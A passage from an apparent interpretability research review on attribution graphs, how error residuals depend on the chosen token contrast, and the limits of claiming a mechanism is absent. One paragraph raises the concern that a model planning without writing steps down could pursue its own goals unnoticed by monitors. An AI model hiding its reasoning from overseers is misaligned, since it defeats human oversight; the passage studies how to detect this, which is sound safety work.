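Arora and colleagues (2026) put more emphasis on the benefits, writing that faithful circuits may reveal reasoning steps that a model does not put into words, which would help people oversee it during training and in use. This does not really conflict with the earlier warning, which is mainly about inferring that a step is absent, not about finding one that is present. Tracing neurons instead of transcoder features also removes one source of gaps, although researchers still have to explain attention and what the neurons mean.

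Hanna and Ameisen come closest to claiming that something is absent. They worry that a model able to plan without writing anything down could pursue its own goals without alerting the people who monitor it. They found little complex planning in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, but planning ability grew with size, and they recommend monitoring it. They call monitoring with feature circuits a significant technical challenge, partly because few large models have open transcoders. Their finding gives some reassurance about the models and tasks they tested, but almost none about much larger models.

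Automation will help more with finding mechanisms than with showing that there are none. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, had a language model rate how interesting each was, and reviewed the top ten themselves, finding two worth reporting. In one, features for rivers were active after "the highway begins to follow the North", although the prompt never mentions water, and when sampled further, the model produced "Fork of the Flathead River". A search like this can turn up mechanisms nobody thought to look for, but it provides no evidence that the other 990 graphs contain nothing of interest, and it doesn't reduce the residual in any graph.

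### Can a convenient contrast hide any residual?

If the importance of a residual depends on the contrast, researchers could choose a contrast that makes it look small. A model's vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, so for almost any answer they could search for a rival token that the errors promote equally, then report that the errors contribute nothing to the choice between the two. A critic could also search for a rival that makes the residual look very large.

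The calculation would be correct in both cases, but irrelevant to the question being asked. Small errors in the choice between "DAG" and some irrelevant token are no reason to trust an explanation of why the model preferred "DAG" to "DAC". That inference would violate the condition that a claim be no broader than its test.

Researchers can also make the choice of contrast harder to abuse by fixing it before they calculate anything, as Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels before intervening. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* goes further and builds the contrast into the graph, which represents only the difference between two models. When a model has several plausible answers, researchers can report how much errors contribute to the chosen answer's lead over each alternative. If errors supply 6% of answer A's lead over one rival and 94% of its lead over another, the graph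 does not explain why the model chose A over both.

A standard contrast would be harder to manipulate, but researchers would still need to consider whether it fits their question. When Hanna and Ameisen trace a single logit, they subtract the average over the whole vocabulary, so in effect they ask why the model favoured this token over an average one. For "an", the answer is largely that the sentence needs an article. The contrast relevant to planning is between "an" and "a", and the features for "accountant" matter much more there.

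People's interests still matter, because they determine which contrast needs explaining. Once someone has chosen a contrast, researchers can measure whether the residual differs across it. For example, the graph of the disguised request could perhaps explain why Haiku refused in English rather than in French, with hardly any contribution from errors, but that is a different question from what triggered the refusal. Claims of absence leave no choice of contrast, since they cover every alternative.
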